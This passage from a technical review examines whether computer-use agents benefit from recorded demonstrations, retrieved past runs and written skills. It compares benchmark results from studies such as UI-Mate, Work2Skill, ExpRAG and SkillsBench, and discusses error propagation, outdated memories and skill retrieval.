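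ShowUI-Aloha completed 217 of the 361 tasks, or 60.1%. This result is not comparable to Instruction Agent's 60%, because Instruction Agent was tested only on tasks that other agents had failed and had a recording of each exact task. The full test had no matching run without recordings. The best unguided system that Zhang and colleagues list scored 56.4, but it used other models and a different scoring method, and they state that the results are not directly comparable.

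A smaller experiment, on 30 of the tasks, is more informative. The agent completed 19 tasks with the recordings (63.3%) and 11 without them (36.7%). The difference is large, but the agent attempted each task only once in each condition. By McNemar's test, a net gain of eight tasks is significant only if the outcome differed between conditions on 16 tasks or fewer. The paper gives only the totals, so we can't tell whether it did.

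Success also varied widely between applications, with a rate of 91.3% in the Chrome browser but 37.6% on tasks that involved several applications. The most common error was choosing the wrong element on the screen, such as one of several similar icons. Adapting the recording better would not prevent such errors.

### How UI-Mate uses a demonstration

UI-Mate, from August 2026, combines a fixed list of subtasks with freedom in how to complete each one. *UI-Mate* represents a demonstration $d$ as $N$ subtasks:

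$$d = (s_1, \ldots, s_N), \qquad s_n = (\ell_n, v_n, u_n)$$

Each subtask $s_n$ has a goal $\ell_n$, a completion criterion $v_n$ that the agent can check on the screen, and a series of advisory steps $u_n$. The expense recording might produce these subtasks:

| Goal | Completion criterion | Advisory steps |
|---|---|---|
| Save the receipt | The file appears in the receipts folder | Open the email from the taxi firm; click on the attachment; click "Save" |
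| Fill in the claim | The form shows the amount and the attached file | Click on "New claim"; type the total; attach the file |
| Send the claim | The claim's status is "Submitted" | Choose the approver; click "Send" |

A pointer $n_t$ records which subtask is current at step $t$. The agent's view of the workflow includes the goals of all subtasks, each marked as done, current or still to do, but the criterion and advisory steps for only the current one. The model chooses its action $a_t$ based on this view, the instruction and the history.

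The agent also has one additional action, which reports that the current subtask is complete. This action moves the pointer:

$$n_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(n_t + 1, N) & \text{if } a_t \text{ reports completion} \\ n_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pointer therefore moves according to what the agent sees on the screen, not how many actions it has taken. If saving the receipt takes three clicks in the recording and eight in the new task, the pointer stays in place longer. However, the agent judges whether the screen meets the criterion, so if it misreads the screen, the pointer moves on too early and never moves back.

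The advisory steps describe what a button looks like but not where it is. When the steps conflict with the screen, the agent should go by the screen. For example, if the expense program shows a foreign-currency warning that wasn't in the recording, the agent should deal with it before continuing.

A model trained on demonstrations could learn to copy the next step without looking at the screen. To discourage this, the Tencent team trained UI-Mate on three kinds of example. In most, the demonstration matches the screen, so the model learns to follow it. In others, some steps don't match, and the correct action differs from the demonstrated one. In the rest, the demonstration is irrelevant and the model has to ignore it.

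The team also left minor actions, such as scrolling and closing pop-up windows, out of the demonstrations used in training. The model had to infer these actions from the screenshots, so it could not simply copy the demonstration even when it matched the task. In use, the agent gets the complete list of steps, which the team found works better. *UI-Mate* gives no scores for a model trained without the mismatched examples, so it is unclear how much those examples help.

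### What a recording of the same task adds

To test the system on office work, the team built OSWorkerBench, a benchmark of 100 long tasks in 41 applications. The main test of demonstrations used 33 of these tasks, each requiring three to five applications. Each demonstration showed the exact task being tested. A stronger agent performed the task, and human annotators finished incomplete parts, removed detours and kept the important actions. The demonstrations were therefore tidier than a typical user's recording, but they did not reveal answers such as the values to enter.

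UI-Mate attempted each task three times with the demonstration and three times without it, under otherwise identical conditions. It fully completed 35 of 99 runs (35.4%) with the demonstration and 17 of 99 (17.2%) without it. The partial score was 81.1% with the demonstration and 67.9% without it. With the demonstration, the partial score was higher on 28 tasks, the same on one and lower on four.

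Much of the benefit seems to have come from keeping the agent from stopping too early. In one task, the agent had to classify six emails from potential customers and then complete several follow-up steps for each promising one. Without the demonstration, it classified all six correctly but followed up on only one of the two promising customers before declaring the task finished. With the demonstration, which showed the same steps repeated for each customer, it handled both more fully, and its score rose from 53% to 98%. Across the 33 tasks, the average run grew from 173 to 216 steps.

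A demonstration can also reveal a distinction that is hard to see on the screen. In Godot, a game-development program, attaching a bullet file to one copy of a character looks almost the same as attaching it to the character's reusable template. Without a demonstration, the agent selected the right file but attached it to the copy. With a demonstration, it edited the template. On ten tasks of this kind, most of them very long, demonstrations raised UI-Mate's average score from 76.8 to 81.2. People had recorded these demonstrations, and the agent also had online tutorials.

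The largest average gain was on 30 OSWorld tasks, where UI-Mate's score rose from 40.3 to 65.8 over five runs per condition. Its score improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on eight and got worse on four. Four of the 18 improved tasks went from failing in every run to succeeding in every run.

The team selected 30 tasks that UI-Mate had failed without a demonstration but that a stronger agent could solve, which left plenty of room for improvement. UI-Mate scores 77.0% without demonstrations on all of OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark. If demonstrations made no difference on the other tasks, the gain on these 30 would raise that overall score by only about two points.

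Selecting tasks that the agent has failed also brings in some it can usually do. When the team reran the 30 tasks without demonstrations, UI-Mate solved six of them in all five runs. The earlier failures may have been bad luck, or the new test conditions may have been more favourable. Comparing the new results with the original failures would have wrongly attributed this improvement to the demonstrations. The team instead ran the tasks afresh both with and without demonstrations, so the 25-point gain is a fair estimate for this set of tasks.

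A demonstration can also lower an agent's success rate, as those six tasks show. With a demonstration, UI-Mate still solved four of them every time, but its success rate fell to 80% on another and to zero on the last. Its average on the six fell from 100% to 80%, while its average on the other 24 tasks rose from 25% to 62%. Six tasks are too few to estimate how often demonstrations do harm. But ordinary work contains many more tasks that an agent already does well, so a user would be wise to try the agent without a recording first.

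### When the recording covers a different task

None of UI-Mate's published scores measures transfer to a changed task. The team prepared material for such a test by pairing 45 OSWorkerBench tasks with human recordings of related tasks, which had the same general structure but different names, values, starting conditions and details.

So far the team has described only a pilot on ten of the 45, without scores. The recordings helped on balance once the team repeated the demonstrated segment to match the true number of items in the new task. Even then, performance was too unstable for the team to make a firm claim.

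That adjustment supplies part of what the agent should work out for itself. For the email with two receipts, someone would have to count the receipts and copy the filing steps before the agent began. This may have been necessary partly because the pointer can't return to "Save the receipt" and "Fill in the claim" for the second receipt once it has passed them. *UI-Mate* says agents still need to learn to extract the transferable structure of a partly matching demonstration and to recognise what the demonstration doesn't cover.

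*Work2Skill* describes a larger test, for which researchers collected 350 human recordings, 64 of tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal office and everyday work, and 286 of OSWorld tasks. Four models attempted the tasks with and without skills written from these recordings. Skills raised the average score by 4.7 to 10.5 points on MyPCBench and by 3.1 to 7.5 points on OSWorld. However, the researchers tested each skill on the same task shown in its recording.

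The researchers then wrote a changed version of each MyPCBench task, with help from GPT-5.6-sol and a human check. Each model attempted these 64 new tasks using the skills it had originally written, without revisions.

| Average score without skill → with skill | Recorded task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 | 73.5 → 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 | 83.3 → 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.4 → 44.6 | 42.9 → 51.6 |
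| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 | 27.8 → 36.3 |

Skills raised scores, which include partial credit, by an average of 7.8 points on the recorded tasks and 7.3 on the changed ones, so nearly all of the gain carried over. The share of fully completed tasks rose by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the recorded tasks and 8.6 on the changed ones. This difference is due to GPT-5.5, whose gain fell from 25.0 to 9.4 points, partly because it completed more of the changed tasks without skills. On the changed tasks, skills let three of the four models complete six more of the 64 tasks each, and the fourth complete four more.

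This is good evidence that a skill made from a recording can help with more than the recorded task, but the changes were limited. Every new task used the same application as the original. Many changed only values, such as a flight to Philadelphia on a Tuesday morning instead of New York on a Friday evening. Others changed a rule, such as choosing the two smallest investments instead of the three largest. A few differed more. In one recording, a user continues an unfinished tax return without submitting it, and the new task was to look up refunds and a confirmation number in an earlier year's return. *Work2Skill* doesn't report separate scores for small and large changes, so the average may mostly reflect the easier cases.

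The researchers also gave the models two other texts made from the same recordings: the list of actions that ShowUI-Aloha produces and a written tutorial. Each raised the average score on the changed tasks by only about one point. Both added little on the recorded tasks too, so they may have been less useful texts overall. The results therefore don't show that a list of actions fails because it preserves the details of the old task. The comparison also left out ShowUI-Aloha's own planner, which is the part designed to adapt the recording.

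An agent may be able to find a procedure by itself if it can practice. In *Encore* (2026), an agent wrote programs to control a simulated robot after the objects had moved to new positions. With three demonstrations from the old layout, its first program succeeded at least once in 11 of 30 test settings. Without demonstrations, its first program never succeeded. After the agent had improved its programs over 15 practice runs, the results were almost equal, at 1,454 successes in 1,500 attempts with demonstrations and 1,437 without.

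In that setting, the demonstrations mainly reduced the amount of practice the agent needed. They may help more in an office, where an agent usually can't send a manager 15 trial claims to find out which one she approves.

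## Does recalling past runs help with unseen tasks?

In the tests of recorded demonstrations, researchers chose which recording to give the agent. An agent with a store of past runs can instead search for ones that resemble its new task. This helps a great deal when the store contains runs of the same type of task, even if the model never trained on that type. It helps much less when the store contains only other types, and can even hurt performance.

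### How an agent finds a relevant run

The simplest method keeps past runs as raw episodes. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, named it ExpRAG, for experience retrieval. It has five steps:

1. An encoder, which is a small language model, turns each stored run into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar texts get similar embeddings.
2. When a new task arrives, the same encoder turns its description into an embedding.
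3. The software compares this embedding with those of all the stored runs and selects the $K$ nearest.
4. It copies those runs into the prompt, marking which ones succeeded and which failed.
5. The model chooses its next action with the runs in view.

Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, at the research company NAVER LABS Europe, write the selection step as follows:

$$(\tau^1, \ldots, \tau^K) = \underset{1 \le i \le N}{\operatorname{arg\,topK}}\ \phi(q_t)\cdot e_i$$

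Here $q_t$ is the search text at step $t$, $\phi$ is the encoder, and $e_i$ is the embedding of stored run $i$ out of $N$. The dot product $\phi(q_t)\cdot e_i$ is a number that is higher when the texts are more similar, and "arg topK" returns the $K$ runs with the highest numbers.

The agent can search its past runs once, using the task description, or search again at every step, using everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent is filing a hotel receipt and the expense program shows a currency warning. A search at the start would find runs that filed other receipts, while a search after the warning might find a run with the same warning. But searching again replaces the runs in the prompt, so the agent's earlier actions stay in the history without the examples they were based on.

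In the NAVER tests, Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, attempted tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with four stored runs in its prompt. Searching for stored runs at every step instead of once raised its success rate on easier types of task from 63.5% to 70.6% but lowered it on harder types from 65.0% to 55.7%.

Including stored runs lengthens the prompt but can reduce the number of steps an agent takes. With four runs, the average prompt grew from about 490 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to about 5,600. The average attempt shrank from 48 steps to 26, so the total time for 134 tasks rose by only 28%.

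The format of past runs also matters. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues normally used JSON, a structured text format. When they put four runs into the prompt as ordinary text instead, the success rate fell from 64.2% to 48.5% for Ministral and from 83.6% to 1.5% for Qwen 2.5-7B, another small model.

### Training an agent to use stored runs

A model that was never trained with stored runs may not use them well. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues therefore compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that added two retrieved runs to every training prompt. They trained only on easy task types and tested on both easy and hard ones.

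In ALFWorld, the easy task types were placing an object, cleaning and placing an object, and examining an object under a lamp. The hard types were heating and placing an object, cooling and placing an object, and placing two objects. The researchers similarly divided the tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Its easy types included boiling and melting substances, and its hard types included mixing paint and growing fruit.

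| Success rate of Ministral 3-8B | ALFWorld, easy | ALFWorld, hard | ScienceWorld, easy | ScienceWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored runs, no training | 54.8% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuning, no stored runs | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning, stored runs only in the test | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning and testing with stored runs | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

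An agent trained with ordinary fine-tuning completed almost all of the easy ALFWorld tasks but failed about two thirds of the hard ones. Adding stored runs to the prompt at test time closed much of the gap, and training with them as well closed most of the rest. Training with stored runs probably helps because it teaches the model that the prompt contains useful examples, when it could otherwise rely on habits it learned in training.

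The other three models gained even more on hard ALFWorld tasks, where training and testing with stored runs raised success rates by 69 to 72 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. On hard ScienceWorld tasks, the gains were 27 points for Ministral, 22 for Qwen 2.5-7B and 16 for a version of Qwen built for long prompts. Gemma 3-4B, the smallest of the four, stayed at about 6% on these tasks, but it improved from 8.2% to 31.8% on easy ScienceWorld tasks.

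The study also found that developers can stop training too early. They often stop when the model starts to get worse at predicting the expert's actions in runs kept out of training, but in tests with Llama-3.1-8B, success on both easy and hard tasks often kept rising long after that point.

### The hard tasks were new only to the weights

For the hard tasks, the agent retrieved its examples from a store of runs of those same task types. The ALFWorld store held 1,805 runs, all produced by a scripted expert. A model that had never trained on heating anything could therefore have two runs in its prompt in which the expert heated something. On the expense example's scale of novelty, this is closer to a change of values than to a new type of task. It is like training an agent on taxi receipts, giving it two past runs with supplier invoices, and asking it to process another invoice.

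In the table, Ministral did better on hard ALFWorld tasks with stored runs and no training than with fine-tuning and no stored runs. This comparison is not entirely fair, because only the untrained model had examples of the hard task types.

The researchers measured how much the type of stored run matters by giving an untrained Ministral four runs from different stores. On hard ALFWorld tasks, it succeeded 62.8% of the time with runs of the hard types, 7.1% with runs of the easy types, and never without stored runs.

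The runs of the easy types contained most of what the agent needed. Cleaning an apple at the sink and putting it on a table is nearly the same procedure as heating it in a microwave and putting it there. The agent's instructions also listed the commands for heating and cooling, but the untrained model could rarely combine these pieces. The high scores therefore mainly show that an agent can follow a close example, which is useful, but they are weak evidence that it can work out a new workflow.

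Results from larger models also suggest that similarity matters. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei and colleagues gave agents a series of tasks and let them retrieve their own earlier runs with a method called ExpRAG. On ALFWorld, ExpRAG raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 51% with an ordinary agent loop to 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24% to 59%. Later tasks in the series can benefit from earlier ones of the same type. Wei and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, in which the agent reorganises its memory as it works. Its gains tended to be larger on benchmarks with more similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude.

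Memories from a different environment can raise or lower an agent's success. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a study from Apple, moved agents' memories between four benchmarks. Memory from each of the other three raised success on SWE-bench, which tests software repair, but lowered it on AppWorld, where an agent works across several apps. The study did not identify the cause. *AGENT KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) replaced raw runs with general lessons extracted from other benchmarks, and GPT-4.1's score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, rose from 55.2% to 61.2%. But the agent also got a second attempt at each task, which may explain some of the gain.

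### Few, mismatched and failed runs

An office agent is unlikely to have 1,805 expert runs of the task it is about to attempt, so Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues retested Ministral on the hard tasks with less suitable stores of runs. Because they averaged these results over three repetitions, the figures for the full store differ slightly from those above.

| What the store contained | ALFWorld, trained with stored runs | ALFWorld, ordinary fine-tuning | ScienceWorld, trained with stored runs | ScienceWorld, ordinary fine-tuning |
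|---|---|---|---|---|
| All expert runs of the hard types | 91.8% | 68.3% | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Five expert runs per hard type | 83.6% | 50.8% | 54.7% | 22.9% |
| Expert runs of the easy types | 41.5% | 29.5% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| The model's own first attempts | 60.7% | 31.1% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| Nothing | 30.6% | 31.1% | 3.1% | 14.6% |

A few relevant runs were nearly as good as hundreds, which is encouraging for ordinary users. With only 15 runs in the ALFWorld store, five for each hard task type, the agent trained with stored runs succeeded 83.6% of the time. The runs could also come from an imperfect expert. When a larger Qwen model supplied them, the agent succeeded 90.2% of the time in ALFWorld but only 38.0% in ScienceWorld.

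The results with mismatched runs are better evidence about new workflows, because the agent had no example of the right type in its training or its store. With runs of the easy types in its store, the agent trained with stored runs scored 11 points higher on hard ALFWorld tasks than with an empty store. In a separate test, the gains were 16 points for Qwen 2.5-7B and 25 points for the long-prompt version, which reached 60.7%. So these agents could adapt some of what they retrieved to a different type of task. But ALFWorld's types share most of their steps, and the best of these results was about 31 points below the same model's result with matching runs.

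In ScienceWorld, training with stored runs apparently made Ministral depend on having a relevant example. When the store was empty, it succeeded on only 3.1% of hard tasks, compared with 14.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mismatched runs raised its success rate to only 9.4%. Gemma showed the same dependence in ALFWorld, where its success rate on hard tasks fell from 73.8% to 4.9% when the store was empty. A company that trains an agent this way to process invoices would need to check how it handles the first one, when the store is still empty, as well as later ones.

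The most surprising result came from storing the model's own first attempts at the hard ALFWorld tasks. All 61 had failed, yet the agent trained with stored runs succeeded 60.7% of the time with them in the store. The failed attempts seem to have come from the model before fine-tuning, since the trained model could solve about 31% of the tasks with an empty store. From a failed attempt, the agent could learn where an egg was, or which cupboards were empty, without learning how to heat the egg. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of knowing such details from that of learning a better procedure, so it is stronger evidence about retrying a task than about attempting a new one.

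Failed runs were much less useful in ScienceWorld, where adding the model's own attempts to the full store of expert runs lowered the success rate from 47.9% to 29.7%. Models without special training can also have trouble using failed runs. When Wei and colleagues stored them along with successful ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate with ExpRAG fell from 59% to 25% in ALFWorld, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 46% to 27% in ScienceWorld. Gemini's success rate in ScienceWorld and Claude's in ALFWorld hardly changed.

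### Agents repeat what similar runs did

One explanation for both the gains and the losses is that agents tend to copy the runs they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. When a new task closely resembles the one in a retrieved run, the agent's output usually resembles that run's output too.

The researchers studied three agents, using GPT-4o-mini for most tests. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another predicted the path a car should take, and the third identified attacks on a computer network. For each task, the researchers measured how similar the task was to the retrieved tasks and how similar the agent's output was to the retrieved outputs. The two measures rose together for all three agents, and also in tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

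Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this correlation does not prove copying. A further experiment with the driving agent gives better evidence. Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance differed from the start, so the content of the stored runs affected what the agent did. When the agent stored every run, the performance gap widened as it worked through more tasks. The researchers call this error propagation.

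For example, suppose an expense agent leaves the currency field unchanged and enters a hotel bill of 90 euros as 90 dollars, and the program accepts it. The store now contains a hotel-bill run that looks successful. When the next hotel bill arrives, that run is the nearest match, so the agent leaves the currency field unchanged again. By the third bill, the two nearest runs both contain the same error.

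Checking runs before storing them reduces the problem. These are the results for the hospital and driving agents:

| What the agent stored | Hospital records, accuracy | Driving, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, only the initial correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

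Storing every run was worse than storing no new ones. Strict checking worked best, but it relied on known answers, which an office agent usually doesn't have. Using a language model's approval instead of strict checking worked well for the hospital agent but poorly for the driving agent. The network agent's accuracy varied much less, from 60.0% when it stored every run to 63.3% with strict checking.

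### A successful run can still mislead

Recalling correct runs can also lower an agent's success rate when something has changed since the runs were stored. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents ten relevant, successful ALFWorld runs that used an older format for some commands. Qwen2.5-14B's success rate fell from 72.4% without the runs to 20.1% with them. Success rates fell less for larger or newer models, from 87.3% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 78.4% to 59.7% for GPT-5.4-mini.

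Converting old commands to the current format, which changed just 19 of 877 lines, raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate to 82.1%. Cutting the stored text from about 15,400 to 2,000 tokens raised it only to 23.1%, so the extra length of the prompt was not the main cause of the low success rate. An office agent could also end up following outdated instructions after a software update, if its best past run includes clicking a button that no longer exists.

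The same study also suggests that stored runs help less when an agent can already handle the basics. With one human example already in the prompt, adding fresh runs in the current format raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate by only 7.5 points, to 79.9%. In the NAVER study, by contrast, the untrained Ministral started at 4.5% on ALFWorld as a whole, so some of its much larger gain probably came from being shown valid sequences of commands.

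Similarity search can retrieve the opposite of what the agent needs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRATA* that an encoder represents "heat tin until it melts" and "cool tin until it solidifies" similarly because they concern the same material. On one family of ScienceWorld tasks, an existing agent with a memory of concrete procedures scored −100, while an agent without memory solved the tasks.

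Zhu and colleagues linked memories of opposite operations, so that retrieving one also brings up a warning not to confuse it with the other. In their system, this raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7, though on only 23 tasks. The software finds opposites using a fixed list of two pairs, heating/cooling and creating/deleting. An expense agent would also need a pair for receipts and refunds, because a 42-dollar refund from a taxi firm may look almost identical to a 42-dollar receipt. If the agent copied the steps for the receipt, it would claim the 42 dollars again instead of recording the refund.

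## Do written workflows and skills help beyond the tasks they were written for?

An agent that recalls a whole past run tends to copy details that mattered only in that run. A written workflow can leave those details out. In many tests, written workflows and skills help with new tasks. But the benefit shrinks when the agent has to find the right skill among thousands, and it almost disappears when nobody has written a skill for that kind of task.

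### From past runs to written workflows

Wang and colleagues developed an early method for turning runs into workflows in 2024. A language model extracts routines that are smaller than a whole task. From a run that files a taxi receipt, it might extract one routine for saving an attachment and another for filling in a claim. Each step of a routine includes a description of the screen, the next action and the reason for it. The routines are added to the prompt for later tasks, where the agent can build larger routines from them, as it did for zip codes.

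On WebArena, most of the benefit remained when each task came from a different template. Wang and colleagues also tested larger changes on Mind2Web, the dataset of tasks on real websites. The table shows how often GPT-4 got a step right, compared with MindAct, an existing agent without workflows.

| Test tasks | MindAct | Workflows from training tasks | Workflows from earlier test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
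| New tasks, known websites | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| New websites | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| New domains | 18.6% | 32.6% | 35.5% |

The workflows from training tasks (middle column) give better evidence of transfer than those the agent wrote during the test (last column), because by the later test tasks it had already practised on the "new" website. With workflows picked at random from the training domains, the agent still beat MindAct by 14 points on new domains. But MindAct presents web pages to the model in a different format, which may explain part of the gap. In a closer comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced the whole example runs in an existing GPT-3.5 agent with workflows, and its accuracy on new tasks rose from 30.6% to 34.6%.

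The advantage was smallest on new websites, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it grows as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. Getting more steps right rarely led to a finished task, and the agent completed at most 4.8% of tasks in any of these tests. In new domains, it completed 0.7% with workflows from training tasks, while MindAct completed 1.0%.

The researchers also turned workflows into functions, each of which the agent could call as a single action. The agent used these functions in only 18.5% of tasks, and they could fail because their steps were fixed. For example, when a user types "New York" into a flight-booking site, the site may show a list of nearby airports, and a function that runs from start to finish cannot stop to choose from the list.

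### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

How much of a task a skill covers matters a great deal. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) compared skills that summarise a whole task with skills that each cover one subtask. They used the same prompt to write both kinds and tested 11 models on tasks involving several apps, office documents and data analysis. The agents worked through a series of tasks and could retrieve skills from earlier ones.

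| Average success | No skills | Skills as text | Skills as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with whole-task skills | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Agent with subtask skills | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

The average differences are small, but individual models could gain or lose far more. On AppWorld, where an agent works across several apps, whole-task skills in code lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 68.1% to 52.3%, while subtask skills in code raised it from 68.3% to 77.5%. On the other two benchmarks, subtask skills changed its score by less than three points in either direction. The agent with subtask skills also planned each subtask separately, which might have explained its better results. To check this, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the agent that had used whole-task skills, and it did better with them on every benchmark.

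They then looked for a way to predict which skills would be useful. Let $c_j$ be the similarity between a skill $s$ and the instruction for task $j$, out of $N$ tasks. They define two properties:

$$\text{specificity}(s) = \Pr\left[\max_j c_j \ge \cos(t_i, t_k)\right] \qquad \text{abstractness}(s) = \frac{\exp H(\text{softmax}(c/0.1))}{N}$$

Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks, $t_i$ and $t_k$, are to each other. For abstractness, a softmax turns the skill's similarities to the tasks into shares that add up to 1. The entropy $H$ is higher when these shares are more even. Abstractness is 1 if the skill is equally similar to every task, and close to $1/N$ if one task's share is nearly 1.

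A skill's utility is the product of how specific it is and how abstract it is. A skill for filing Tuesday's 42-dollar taxi receipt would be specific but not abstract, and advice to work carefully would be abstract but not specific. A skill for attaching a saved document to a form should do reasonably well on both.

Feng and colleagues sorted tasks by the average utility of the skills the agent had retrieved. For the agent with subtask skills, the success rate rose from 22.8% in the lowest group to 31.0% in the highest. Easier tasks might have closer matches, so the researchers also split the skill library in half by utility and reran the same tasks with each half. The agent did better with the high-utility half.

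### Rules that are too broad

A skill can also go wrong when someone revises it to fix a particular failure. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested five methods that revise a skill after each round of practice, plus a skill that the model wrote once. They tested all six with one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, on six benchmarks, for a total of 36 results. In 21 results, the skill improved performance on the practice tasks. On held-out tasks of the same type, five of these 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. In ten of the 36 results, the agent did worse on the held-out tasks than it did without a skill.

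The skills that worked poorly on new tasks often turned a fix for one task into a rule for all of them. One skill had the agent create a summary file when the task required it. An edit changed the instruction to "always" create one, which raised success by 5 points on practice tasks but lowered it by 5 on held-out tasks. Some broad edits helped, though. After another edit added general checks on the output files, success rose by 2.5 points on practice tasks and 10 on held-out tasks. The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks each, so a single task could change a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points.

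An expense skill could go wrong in the same way. If the agent once forgot to convert a hotel bill from euros, the revised skill might require converting every bill to dollars, which would be wrong for an employee whose office pays claims in euros. A reader may not be able to spot such a mistake in advance. When Piao and colleagues asked another model to judge finished skills from their text alone, its ranking agreed with the test results in 86% of pairs, but it was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit.

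### How an agent decides to load a skill

Anthropic introduced skills for its programming agent in October 2025, and OpenAI and others soon adopted the idea. A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file that contains a name, a short description and instructions. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main agent programs use these files. At the start of a session, the program puts only the names and descriptions of the installed skills in the prompt. It loads a skill's full instructions only after the model decides, based on the name and description, that the skill applies. The model opens any scripts or reference files as it needs them.

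This saves space, but the model has to recognise a useful skill from a sentence or two. The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions* describes an evaluation by the software company Vercel in which the agent did not load the available skill in 56% of cases. The agent passed every test when the same kind of guidance was in a file that loaded automatically, but at most 79% of tests when it was in a skill. Automatic loading is practical for a few pages of guidance but not for thousands of skills.

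### Skills that a person picked

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help when a person has already chosen the right ones. Its 87 tasks cover eight areas, including finance, office work, software and natural science, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the agent loop. Each combination attempted every task three times with the chosen skills and three times without.

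The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code harness but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Gains averaged 28.8 points in natural science, 12.6 in office work and 11.6 in software engineering, perhaps because the models already knew more about the last two areas.

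Agents gained less when they were given many skills or very detailed ones. Scores rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, but by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. The most exhaustive skills added only 0.7 points. On 13 tasks, the average score fell. Li and colleagues found that a skill could make the agent follow an unnecessarily heavy procedure or replace a better method that it would have used by itself.

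In three configurations, the agent also wrote its own skills before each task and then used only those. Scores were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. The agent sometimes never found the skills it had written, and some skills stated errors as fact. By contrast, skills drawn from recordings of people at work helped all four models in the *Work2Skill* tests, perhaps because the recordings supplied new information.

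Critics object that the skills in SkillsBench nearly spell out the solutions. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, give the example of a task that involves finding the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. An agent can get most of the answer by combining three skills. One explains how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the data on flood thresholds, and the third contains code for counting flood days.

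The June version of SkillsBench has rules against tailoring skills to its tasks. Contributors must write skills for a whole class of problems, and software rejects skills that contain a task's file names, special numbers or expected output. But a skill can meet these rules and still fit the task very closely. Li and colleagues also rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which probably makes the average gain larger than it would be on ordinary work. SkillsBench is therefore good evidence that a well-chosen skill can help a lot, but it doesn't show how much help to expect from whatever skills a user happens to have.

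### Searching among 34,198 skills

Liu and colleagues tested that situation in April 2026. They collected 34,198 public skills and used 84 tasks from an earlier version of SkillsBench. Over a series of settings, they gradually removed the help a person had provided. Each model attempted each task three times per setting.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
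|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Hand-picked, agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Hand-picked, mixed with distracting skills | 43.5% | — | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a library that includes the hand-picked skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the library without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

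Claude scored 20 points higher when told to load the right skills than when it had none. In the last search setting, it scored only 3 points higher than with no skills, while Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower. With 252 runs per setting, the differences in that last setting amount to about eight more successes for Claude, five fewer for Kimi and two fewer for Qwen. They are too small to show that general skills helped Claude or harmed the other two.

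The settings separate three kinds of failure. The first is selection, when the right skill is available but the agent doesn't load it. This accounted for about 12 of the 17 points Claude lost. When it could choose what to load, Claude loaded all the hand-picked skills in 49% of runs, and in only 31% when distracting skills were added. Kimi loaded skills much more often but scored no higher than Claude, so loading a skill doesn't guarantee using it well.

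Li and colleagues, however, found that agents usually did discover the skills they needed. The two results are compatible. In SkillsBench, agents had only the task's own skills and those built into the harness, and Li and colleagues counted a success if the agent opened any of the task's skills. They also tested newer models.

The second failure is retrieval, when the search doesn't find the right skill. Even the best method, which let the agent try several queries and inspect the results, returned only 65.5% of the hand-picked skills in its top five results on average. A single search using the task description found 47.0%.

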